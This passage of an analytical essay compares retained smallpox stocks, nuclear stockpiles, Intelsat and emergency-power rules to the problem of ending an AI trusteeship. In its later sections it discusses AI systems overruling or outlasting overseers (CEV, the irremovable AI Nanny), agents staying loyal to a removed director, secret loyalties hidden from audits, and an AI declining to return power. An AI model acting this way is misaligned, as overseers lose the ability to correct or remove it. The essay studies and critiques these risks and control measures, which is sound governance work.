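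The laboratories influence the committee through evidence rather than numbers, since members from elsewhere cannot repeat live-virus experiments in their own laboratories. Of the 17 members WHO lists, only Inger Damon has worked at either laboratory, and WHO lists the laboratories' own representatives separately. Most members have also made careers in poxviruses or biodefence. Damon, Damaso and McFadden (2014) argued in *Are We There Yet?* that the research was unfinished and that WHO was reading "essential for public health" too narrowly. Damon worked at CDC at the time, and both she and Damaso now sit on the committee. They may well be right about the science, but people who think a field has little left to discover are less likely to spend their careers in it.

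Campaigners who want the virus destroyed say the research is being expanded to justify its continuation. According to the People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, a 2011 review had effectively found the programme near its end, yet the number of projects was growing. The group thought sequencing, for one, was plainly finished. WHO slides on the 2020 to 2023 programme still list CDC as sequencing 40 samples of the virus and VECTOR as sequencing 50 of its remaining 88.

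Outsiders have overruled the experts at least once. The committee approved genetic engineering of the virus in the mid-2000s, but other governments and campaigners objected, and the Assembly ruled it out in 2007, as Third World Network describes. Delegates don't need laboratory training to have a view on whether anyone should modify smallpox, but it is much harder for them to overrule the experts on whether a third antiviral drug requires live virus.

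### Destroy or keep

Laboratories have accidents, as Parker's death showed. In September 2019 a gas explosion during repairs at VECTOR started a fire, though Russian officials said it had not put any dangerous material at risk. WHO's inspectors are supposed to visit every two years, but WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show no inspections at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap that included the COVID-19 pandemic. An employee could also steal a sample. Because countries stopped routine vaccination around 1980, most people now alive have no protection.

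People in poor countries would suffer most if smallpox escaped from a laboratory, and they have the least to gain from the research. WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024) reports that its head of emergencies admitted poor countries did not get the same tests, vaccines and treatments as rich ones during the mpox outbreak that began in 2022. At the same meeting, Thailand's delegate repeated that the laboratories should destroy the smallpox virus. She said that until they did, the countries that wanted to keep it should pay for developing countries to get the new vaccines and medicines cheaply.

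Supporters of retention reply that destroying the official stocks would not remove any undeclared ones. In 2014 staff at a US government laboratory near Washington found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained smallpox virus. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons programme who defected in 1992, said it had produced smallpox by the tonne. Supporters argue that if somebody may still have the virus, the world needs drugs and tests that work against it, and scientists can confirm that they work only by trying them on smallpox virus itself. The committee noted in 2001 that some chemicals blocked related viruses but not necessarily smallpox.

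That argument has some merit, but it is weaker than it looks. American regulators approved tecovirimat on evidence from animals infected with monkeypox and rabbitpox, because no animal gets smallpox in a way that closely enough resembles the human disease. Researchers used the live smallpox virus to check that the drug also blocked it in cells. The live virus is useful for that final check, but access to it has not been what limits drug development.

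The mpox outbreak changed more minds than this dispute did. Third World Network reported that African countries had proposed the 2010 deadline and that Namibia had argued for it. In January 2024 the delegate speaking for WHO's African members welcomed the committee's findings and its call for further drug research. She also asked for tests that poor countries could use, which suggests that many governments would accept the risk in return for a share of the benefits.

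### When destroying the vials is not enough

In 2016 the committee learned that scientists had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Genome sequences of smallpox are public. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, a review article, concludes that destroying the stocks is pointless because the virus could be recreated and hidden stocks may exist. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, an earlier article, accepts that scientists could recreate the virus but still favours destruction, partly because any new case would then have to be a deliberate attack. The forgotten vials found in 2014 weaken that argument, since a new case could also come from an accident with a stock nobody knew about.

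The ability to synthesise smallpox weakens the arguments both for destroying the remaining stocks and for keeping them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a release is 1 in 10,000 from the two laboratories and 3 in 10,000 from hidden stocks or synthesis. Destroying the laboratories' stocks would cut the total from 4 in 10,000 to 3. Keeping them would be worth the extra risk only if research with the virus made outbreaks at least a quarter less harmful. If easier synthesis tripled the second risk to 9 in 10,000, research would only have to make outbreaks a tenth less harmful. But easier synthesis also makes the stocks less valuable as a reserve, because an authorised laboratory could rebuild the virus if it needed to.

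In 1986, when the first committee recommended destruction, nobody had sequenced the virus, so destroying the known vials would have come close to ending the ability to produce it. The experts wanted to preserve the scientific information first. According to WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016), the committee set up in 1990 was to oversee the cloning and sequencing of the virus as well as its destruction. By 1996 scientists were confident that they had the full genetic blueprint and no longer needed the virus itself. But with the sequence known, the virus could be recreated even if the stocks were destroyed. The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* says that destroying the stocks in 1996 would have prevented the risk of synthesis. That would have been true in 1986, but by 1996 it was too late.

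Destroying the stocks now would remove the risk of an accident or theft at Atlanta or VECTOR, but someone would always have to guard against new copies. WHO's rules already forbid anyone to try to make live virus from DNA and forbid other laboratories to hold more than a fifth of the genome, but each country has to write these rules into its own law. The stocks' former keepers would be best qualified to enforce them.

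A founder who wants an AI trust to end by destroying a model has to act before the method spreads. Deleting the weights would matter most while few people know how to train such a model and chips are scarce. Publishing the research first, to make sure nothing valuable is lost, would repeat the mistake made with smallpox in the 1990s.

### How expertise makes a trustee permanent

The sociologist Robert Michels described the general problem in *Political Parties* (1911), a study of European socialist parties, above all Germany's Social Democrats. These parties believed in equality, and their members could vote the leaders out. But a large party needs people who understand finance, law and parliamentary procedure. Leaders learned these things on the job, while members working in factories did not. After a few years nobody else could run the party, so the members kept re-electing the same people.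 Michels noticed that leaders who met opposition would offer to resign, which looked modest but reminded members how much they needed their leaders. OpenAI's staff applied similar pressure in 2023 by threatening to leave.

The problem is harder with nuclear energy, because a reactor, unlike a party, may not survive a year of bad management. In his 1972 essay "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called nuclear power a "Faustian bargain". Society would get almost unlimited energy but would need careful, stable institutions for as long as the plants and their waste were dangerous. Plutonium takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Weinberg compared the experts this would require to the "military priesthood" that guards nuclear weapons. He also saw that good design can reduce the need for guardians, and favoured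 burying waste in salt beds partly because it would then need little watching.

American nuclear warheads are an example of a stockpile whose expert keepers certify their own usefulness. The United States stopped explosive testing of its warheads in 1992. Since the mid-1990s, the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have reported each year on whether the warheads are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to test again. The general or admiral who commands the nuclear forces reports separately. By law, the cabinet secretaries who receive these reports must pass them to the president unaltered, which protects an honest director from political pressure.

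Outsiders can hardly check the letters because the data are secret, the computer models belong to the laboratories, and most of the designers who took part in real tests have retired. The government then pays the same laboratories to resolve the uncertainties that their directors describe. The directors don't necessarily exaggerate, since for decades they reported no need for an explosive test, though testing might have brought their laboratories money and prestige. But Congress is unlikely to close a laboratory whatever its director reports, because sound warheads are a sign that the laboratory's work succeeds and problems are a reason to give it more money.

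The same circle can form around an AI trustee without any bad faith. Outsiders cannot judge the danger, because safety requires secrecy. No successor gains experience, because the trustee gives few people access. When somebody asks whether the trust should end, the only people informed enough to answer are those who would lose their jobs, and they sincerely believe that they are the most careful people available. Anthropic has described its founders as "distinctly equipped", but even if that is true, a trust that relies on their abilities cannot outlast them.

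### Making the experts replaceable

The United States founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor, and the two now review each other's warheads. The laboratories that hold smallpox are also rivals, in countries that distrust each other, and either would be quick to expose a false claim by the other. Yet both governments want to keep the virus. Rivals can find each other's errors but are unlikely to question an interest they share, so two AI laboratories reviewing each other would probably still agree that AI laboratories are needed.

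Outside reviewers can do better if they see the secret data. In 2006 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the weapons laboratories' studies of how plutonium ages. Officials had assumed the plutonium cores of warheads might last 45 to 60 years. JASON found that most types would last at least a century, which weakened the case for a new warhead the laboratories wanted to build, and Congress soon stopped funding it. But reviewers depend on whoever pays them. The Pentagon dropped its contract with JASON in 2019, and the group survived because the agency that runs the weapons laboratories hired it. An AI trust could pay its reviewers from a fund that the trustees do not control.

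Reviewers' findings also depend on the question they are given. When the US National Academies examined smallpox medicines in 2023 and 2024, the scope included listing ways live-virus research could be beneficial. Any competent committee can produce such a list. It would be more useful to ask what the world would lose, and how much its risk would fall, if the research stopped next year.

Training a successor directly addresses Michels's problem of oligarchy. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an exception, the American printers' union, where two internal parties regularly replaced each other in office. Printers ran many clubs and local shop organisations, so plenty of members had learned to lead before they stood for election. An AI trust could place staff from the intended successor inside the laboratory and, once a year, have them run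 the system for several weeks without the trustee's people. Any failures would show everyone what they still had to learn.

However, every trained outsider is another person who could leak or misuse the capability. Governments cut the smallpox stocks to two laboratories for that reason. The compromise is probably to train one successor team, as small and as closely vetted as the trustee's own.

Published criteria have fewer drawbacks. Had the Assembly turned the committee's 2018 opinion into a rule, the approval of a second, different drug in 2021 could have triggered a vote on whether to end live-virus drug research. The experts could still have argued for a third drug, but they would have needed to persuade others. Each use of the capability should also have its own criteria, so that one unfinished project does not prolong the rest. Thailand's proposal would also make the countries that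 want more time pay for it.

### Would capable AI make experts easier to replace?

AI should, in some ways, make experts easier to check and replace. An outside reviewer with a good AI system could read a laboratory's records in days, repeat its calculations and look for omitted results. A successor's staff could learn faster with a system that answers their questions. An ordinary party member could now learn from a chatbot much of what Michels's leaders knew, such as accounts and parliamentary rules.

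Access would remain a problem, because better tools help reviewers understand documents but don't make a laboratory hand them over. METR's reviewers at Anthropic had the skill to judge the evidence, but the company redacted much of it before publication.

Some expertise isn't written down. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, from interviews with American bomb designers, that much of the designers' skill was tacit and passed on by working together. If designers stopped training successors, the world might in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons. AI that recorded such skills would make the experts replaceable, which would help with a handover. But it would also preserve the capability after they had gone, which could undermine a plan to end a trust by destroying what it holds.

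The reviewers and the successor might also use the trustee's own AI in their work, in which case they would still depend on the trustee's expertise, only less visibly. Reviewers would do better with a system from another developer, even a somewhat weaker one, and with enough trained people to notice when its answers make no sense.

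## Proposals for an AI trustee that must hand over

The smallpox laboratories have kept their virus partly because nobody decided in advance how much research would be enough. A few proposals for powerful AI try to decide in advance how the trust will end, by writing a handover into a treaty or, where the trustee is itself an AI, into its goals.

### A procedure that may replace itself

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what the builders of the first superintelligent AI should tell it to do, supposing they knew how to make it obey. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. The essay proposes an AI that would correct for such mistakes on behalf of all humanity. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they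 wished to be, and act where those predictions agreed. It would need more agreement to steer the world towards a particular future than to rule one out. If the predictions were too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut down.

Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure. Once running, it would work out what people would want in its place, which could be a better version of the procedure, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. If people would want no AI, it would shut itself down. The aim of letting people replace the procedure also led Yudkowsky to reject an AI that served each person's wishes separately. People could never use such an AI to change the rules between them, whereas a collective procedure could later choose an individual one.

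Yudkowsky also expected control to pass gradually to ordinary voting. The AI would overrule people's decisions only where they would predictably regret them, and it would do so less often as people grew wiser.

The weakest part of the design is the AI's role as certifier. Sun Yat-sen's officials were to judge whether real counties were ready for democracy, whereas this AI would judge by predicting what wiser versions of people would say, and nobody could question those versions. Yudkowsky held that between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement settles the matter. He exempted the AI from this rule because humans predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. A well-built AI might deserve the exemption, but the people it overruled could hardly tell it from a badly built one, since both would predict their eventual approval.

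One possible check was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky was unsure about this, because even a good future would contain something that horrified a present-day judge, as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. The judge would also have only one chance to refuse. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this target as one for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

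### A nanny with a 200-year term

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought nobody had any idea how to build Yudkowsky's AI and looked for something to protect humanity in the meantime. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a vast number of robots. It would help to end disease and scarcity, and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, while people learned how to create a much more powerful AI safely. Its goals would strongly discourage it from changing those goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence or doing anything a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

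The fixed term conflicts with the Nanny's goal of preventing technologies that could threaten its work. A more intelligent AI is the clearest example of such a technology, so the Nanny might suppress research on its own successor for 200 years and then have nothing to hand over to. If the hard problems were still unsolved by then, Goertzel suggested launching the Nanny again for a couple of hundred years, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel's 2012 paper, also considers a Nanny that would hold off more powerful AI forever.

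The Nanny proposal is weakest on removal, because nobody can dismiss the Nanny. Goertzel raised the possibility that someone might notice a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake, and replied "Oops." An override would fix this, but whoever held it would rule the world. Goertzel saw part of this problem. He noted that people might torture the developers to get a secret password, and thought an open, democratic, international project would make a hidden override less likely.

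It is also doubtful that a Nanny would be easier to build than a fully safe superintelligence. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the same problems. Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, objects that Goertzel's version is still superintelligent and hard to control, and looks for the simplest AI that could do the job.

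### How Intelsat's first terms ended

The satellite consortium Intelsat had a scheduled renegotiation in which its most powerful member lost its majority. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In 1962 the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company with some directors chosen by the president, to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. The United States had the technology to do this alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a system that served only rich countries.

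In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed another 12.5 percentage points from its allies. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

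The Europeans accepted this in return for a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in later talks. The American negotiators therefore tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

Intelsat's interim agreements aimed for permanent terms by January 1970. Talks opened in February 1969, the parties agreed a text in May 1971, and the permanent terms took effect in February 1973. The interim terms applied until then, which kept the American majority in place for three extra years. The permanent terms capped the US vote at 40%, however much it used the satellites, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat, and the end of the Cold War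 removed much of America's reason for supporting it. It became a private company in 2001.

The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat three years late, a short delay compared with South Africa's in Namibia. By 1973 it already had most of what it wanted from Intelsat, including global coverage and a type of satellite that suited developing countries. It also depended on foreign governments to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. Above all, its lead was shrinking, so its majority would have become harder to defend every year.

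### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a short draft treaty on the same model. Forethought calls the draft a work in progress. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop large training runs outside the project, and the project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI. The treaty would be interim, with "definitive arrangements" due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

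Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the treaty should be temporary. The project's board would decide what goals its AI pursued. If the AI then improved very quickly, the project could outmatch every government and become a world government without anyone planning it. People could design such a government much better later, with more time and AI's help, so they should not let the first version become permanent.

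| Question | Coherent Extrapolated Volition | AI Nanny | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the trustee? | Its programmers | A group of governments, or whoever builds it first | Member governments |
| Who can remove it? | Nobody, unless the AI predicts that people would want it gone | Nobody | Member governments, by amending the treaty with two-thirds of votes |
| What ends it? | A prediction that people would want something else | A more intelligent AI, within 200 years | New arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045 |
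| Who certifies this? | The AI | The Nanny | An expert committee, if members dispute whether AGI has arrived |
| What happens by default? | It continues | It hands over, unless people launch it again | The draft does not specify |
| Who can enforce the end? | The AI | The Nanny | Founding members, through kill switches and shared keys |

The biggest gap in Intelsat for AGI is that it sets no default if the members fail to agree on new arrangements. If the interim terms carried on, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its 52% of the votes. It could also block any new agreement, because amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes and all the other members together hold at most 48%.

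The United States might even be able to rewrite the treaty alone. Companies may buy up to 23% of the equity, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. In Forethought's summary of the plan, changes also require the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty text omits that requirement.

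The countdown to the deadline also starts late. Forethought sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people, and thinks a decisive lead could follow soon after. If the project took a year after AGI to gain that lead, the other members would wait four more years for negotiations in which they had no leverage. It would be better to start the countdown at an earlier milestone, while the Netherlands and Japan could still threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips.

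### Renewal that gets harder each time

The treaty could instead provide that the project's powers lapse unless members renew them, with each renewal needing a larger vote than the last. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes such a schedule for emergency powers after terrorist attacks. The government could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two or three months. Another two months would take 60% of the vote, the next two months 70%, and every extension after that 80%.

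Suppose that 65 of 100 legislators firmly support the emergency. They win the first vote easily and the second by five votes. The third needs 70, so it fails by five votes and the powers lapse four to six months after the emergency began. If 79 legislators supported the emergency, they would win the third vote and lose the fourth.

Ackerman expected the rising threshold to change behaviour even before it ended an emergency. A president who will need opposition votes in a few months has a reason to use the powers carefully. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it at first, when it will pass anyway, and later refuse on the grounds that they have already supported it twice. To give the minority the information it needs to judge the emergency, opposition members would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, which would get immediate access to every document. After an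 emergency ended, the threshold for declaring a new one would come down in stages, one every two months. Otherwise a government could let the old emergency lapse and declare another the next day with a simple majority.

Section 37 of South Africa's constitution contains a milder version. A state of emergency lasts for up to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members and every later one needs 60%, so the same 65 legislators out of 100 could win every vote. From 1994 to 2019 the African National Congress held more than 60% of the seats and could have kept extending an emergency indefinitely without any other party's help.

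The government could also avoid the vote. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law instead of using section 37. A minister could renew it every month without asking the Assembly, and it lasted just over two years. The powers were narrower than those of a full emergency, but the episode suggests that an AI trust should apply the rising threshold according to what the trustee does with the system, whatever the trustee calls it.

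In Forethought's project, Ackerman's schedule would gradually give more say to countries that otherwise have little. The United States could win the first vote alone with its 52%. It would need 8 more points for the second, which the other founders could supply from their 15. But the nine founders hold only 67% in total, so the third renewal would need votes from other countries. For AI, the intervals would probably have to be about a year, because a laboratory could not operate on two-month permits.

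The drawback is that a threshold of 80% lets any group with slightly more than a fifth of the votes end the arrangement or demand concessions for keeping it. That is tolerable for a trustee's power to run an AI system, but not for a ban on dangerous training runs. Replying to Ackerman in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) distrusted the whole idea of setting aside the ordinary constitution in emergencies.

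### When the AI still obeys the old trustee

A vote against renewal matters only if somebody carries it out. Ackerman points to the early Roman Republic, where a dictator could serve for at most six months and the official who appointed him could not choose himself. Rome named about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none overstayed. These dictators depended on the Senate for money, and their soldiers were citizens who expected to go home. Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title without the time limit. Their soldiers looked to them personally for pay and land, and had already marched on Rome with them.

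If the members of an ordinary organisation voted out its director, the guards would stop letting the old director in, the engineers would cancel the director's passwords and the bank's staff would refuse the director's signature. Each of these people can choose whom to obey, and most would follow the law. But if the members of an AI project voted out its director while AI agents controlled the doors, passwords and payments, and training had made those agents loyal to the director, the director would stay in control.

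Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the need for many people's cooperation has limited would-be dictators throughout history, and that AI could remove this check. They describe three ways a small group could get around it. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to the head of an organisation or a state. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI models, which might pass it on to the later models they help to train. Or a few people could keep the most advanced systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons, as if they had a huge expert staff that never leaks information.

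Their most direct remedy is a rule that AI systems must refuse to help anyone seize power, including the people in charge of them. Anthropic adopted a version of this for its own models in January 2026. Its published constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the rule has several weaknesses:

- The AI has to decide who is legitimate. Russia and most Western governments could not agree on whether Christian Schmidt was Bosnia's High Representative, and a trustee facing removal would certainly claim that the vote was invalid.
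- Whoever controls training can train the rule out, or use an older model that never had it.
- A trustee can split the work into small tasks that look harmless, such as ordering chips or writing a security audit.
- An AI that refuses orders from its overseers is harder to correct if its judgement is bad, and people would be relying on that judgement at the worst possible moment.

The trust document could make legitimacy much easier to judge by naming one certifier, such as a court or a panel, whose signed notice ends a trustee's authority. The builders could train the AI to check for that notice, so it would only have to verify a signature and would not need a theory of lawful government. The certifier would need strong protection, because stealing its signing key would be a quick way to take over the project.

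Forethought's treaty relies on hardware and cryptography. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and, if technically feasible, divide them so that unlocking them would take at least two-thirds of the founding members. Cryptographers have had a method for this since 1979, called secret sharing, which can split a key into nine parts so that any six rebuild it and any five reveal nothing. Any four of the nine founders could then prevent the other five from unlocking the model.

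The locks would work best while the model was switched off. Using it requires decrypting the weights inside a computer, and half the project's computers would be on American soil. Whoever controlled those computers could try to copy the weights while the model was running, so the chips would have to protect the weights. The kill switches also let each founder stop the whole project, which a government could abuse in an unrelated dispute. A trustee planning to stay in control would have a superhuman AI to help disable the switches, so the other founders would have to test them regularly without warning.

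Davidson and colleagues also want outsiders to audit models for secret loyalties, although a model trained to hide one might behave well in every test. They would have developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that nobody had an advantage big enough for a coup. They advise governments to avoid a single central AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. That advice is in tension with Intelsat for AGI, which is meant to give one project at least a temporary monopoly. Forethought published both proposals, and it lists concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of Intelsat for AGI. The choice probably depends on whether you worry more about a race between laboratories or a single dominant project.

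A LessWrong commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* raised a risk that might make a removed trustee hesitate to seize power with AI. The trustee would have to trust the AI to do the job, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI capable of taking over a country for someone might not hand it over afterwards.

### The case for waiting

Ending the trust early also has dangers. If the trustee is ahead of careless or hostile rivals, dissolving the trust might give them the lead. Forethought values its project's lead mainly because it would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, and thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. A divided successor might be unable to slow down.

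The safety work may not be finished either. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose stopping dangerous AI research through legal bans and verification. They work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Yudkowsky's 2004 essay under an earlier name and thinks such a halt should be able to last for decades if needed. The paper acknowledges that there is no political will for the agreement yet and that new methods of developing AI could make it less effective.

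The successor may also be unready or dangerous. Forethought opposes handing its project to a worldwide democracy at the outset. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The survey is a good reason to be careful about when to hand over, but the project would also govern the people it left out, who might reasonably prefer a flawed vote to none.

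How long an AI trustee should wait before handing over depends on how fast its successor becomes ready and how fast the trustee becomes harder to remove, and nobody knows either rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handover today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe because the successor is unready, and that this risk halves every two years as the successor learns. Suppose also that each year of delay adds 2 percentage points to the risk that the trustee becomes impossible to remove. The two risks add up to 10% for a handover now, 9% after two years and 10.5% after four, so two years is about right. If the second risk grew by only 1 point a year, four years would be better. If it grew by 5 points a year, waiting even one year would raise the total to about 12%, so the trustee should hand over at once. The trustee knows more than anyone else about both rates, and has an obvious reason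 to overstate the first risk and understate the second.

Rivals and unfinished safety work are reasons to keep restrictions on AI, but a new board could enforce them just as well. Only an unready successor is a reason to keep the same people in charge, and they partly control whether the successor is ready. A trustee who asks for more time on this ground should have to show what training the successor has received since the last renewal, and the successor should be able to confirm or dispute this.
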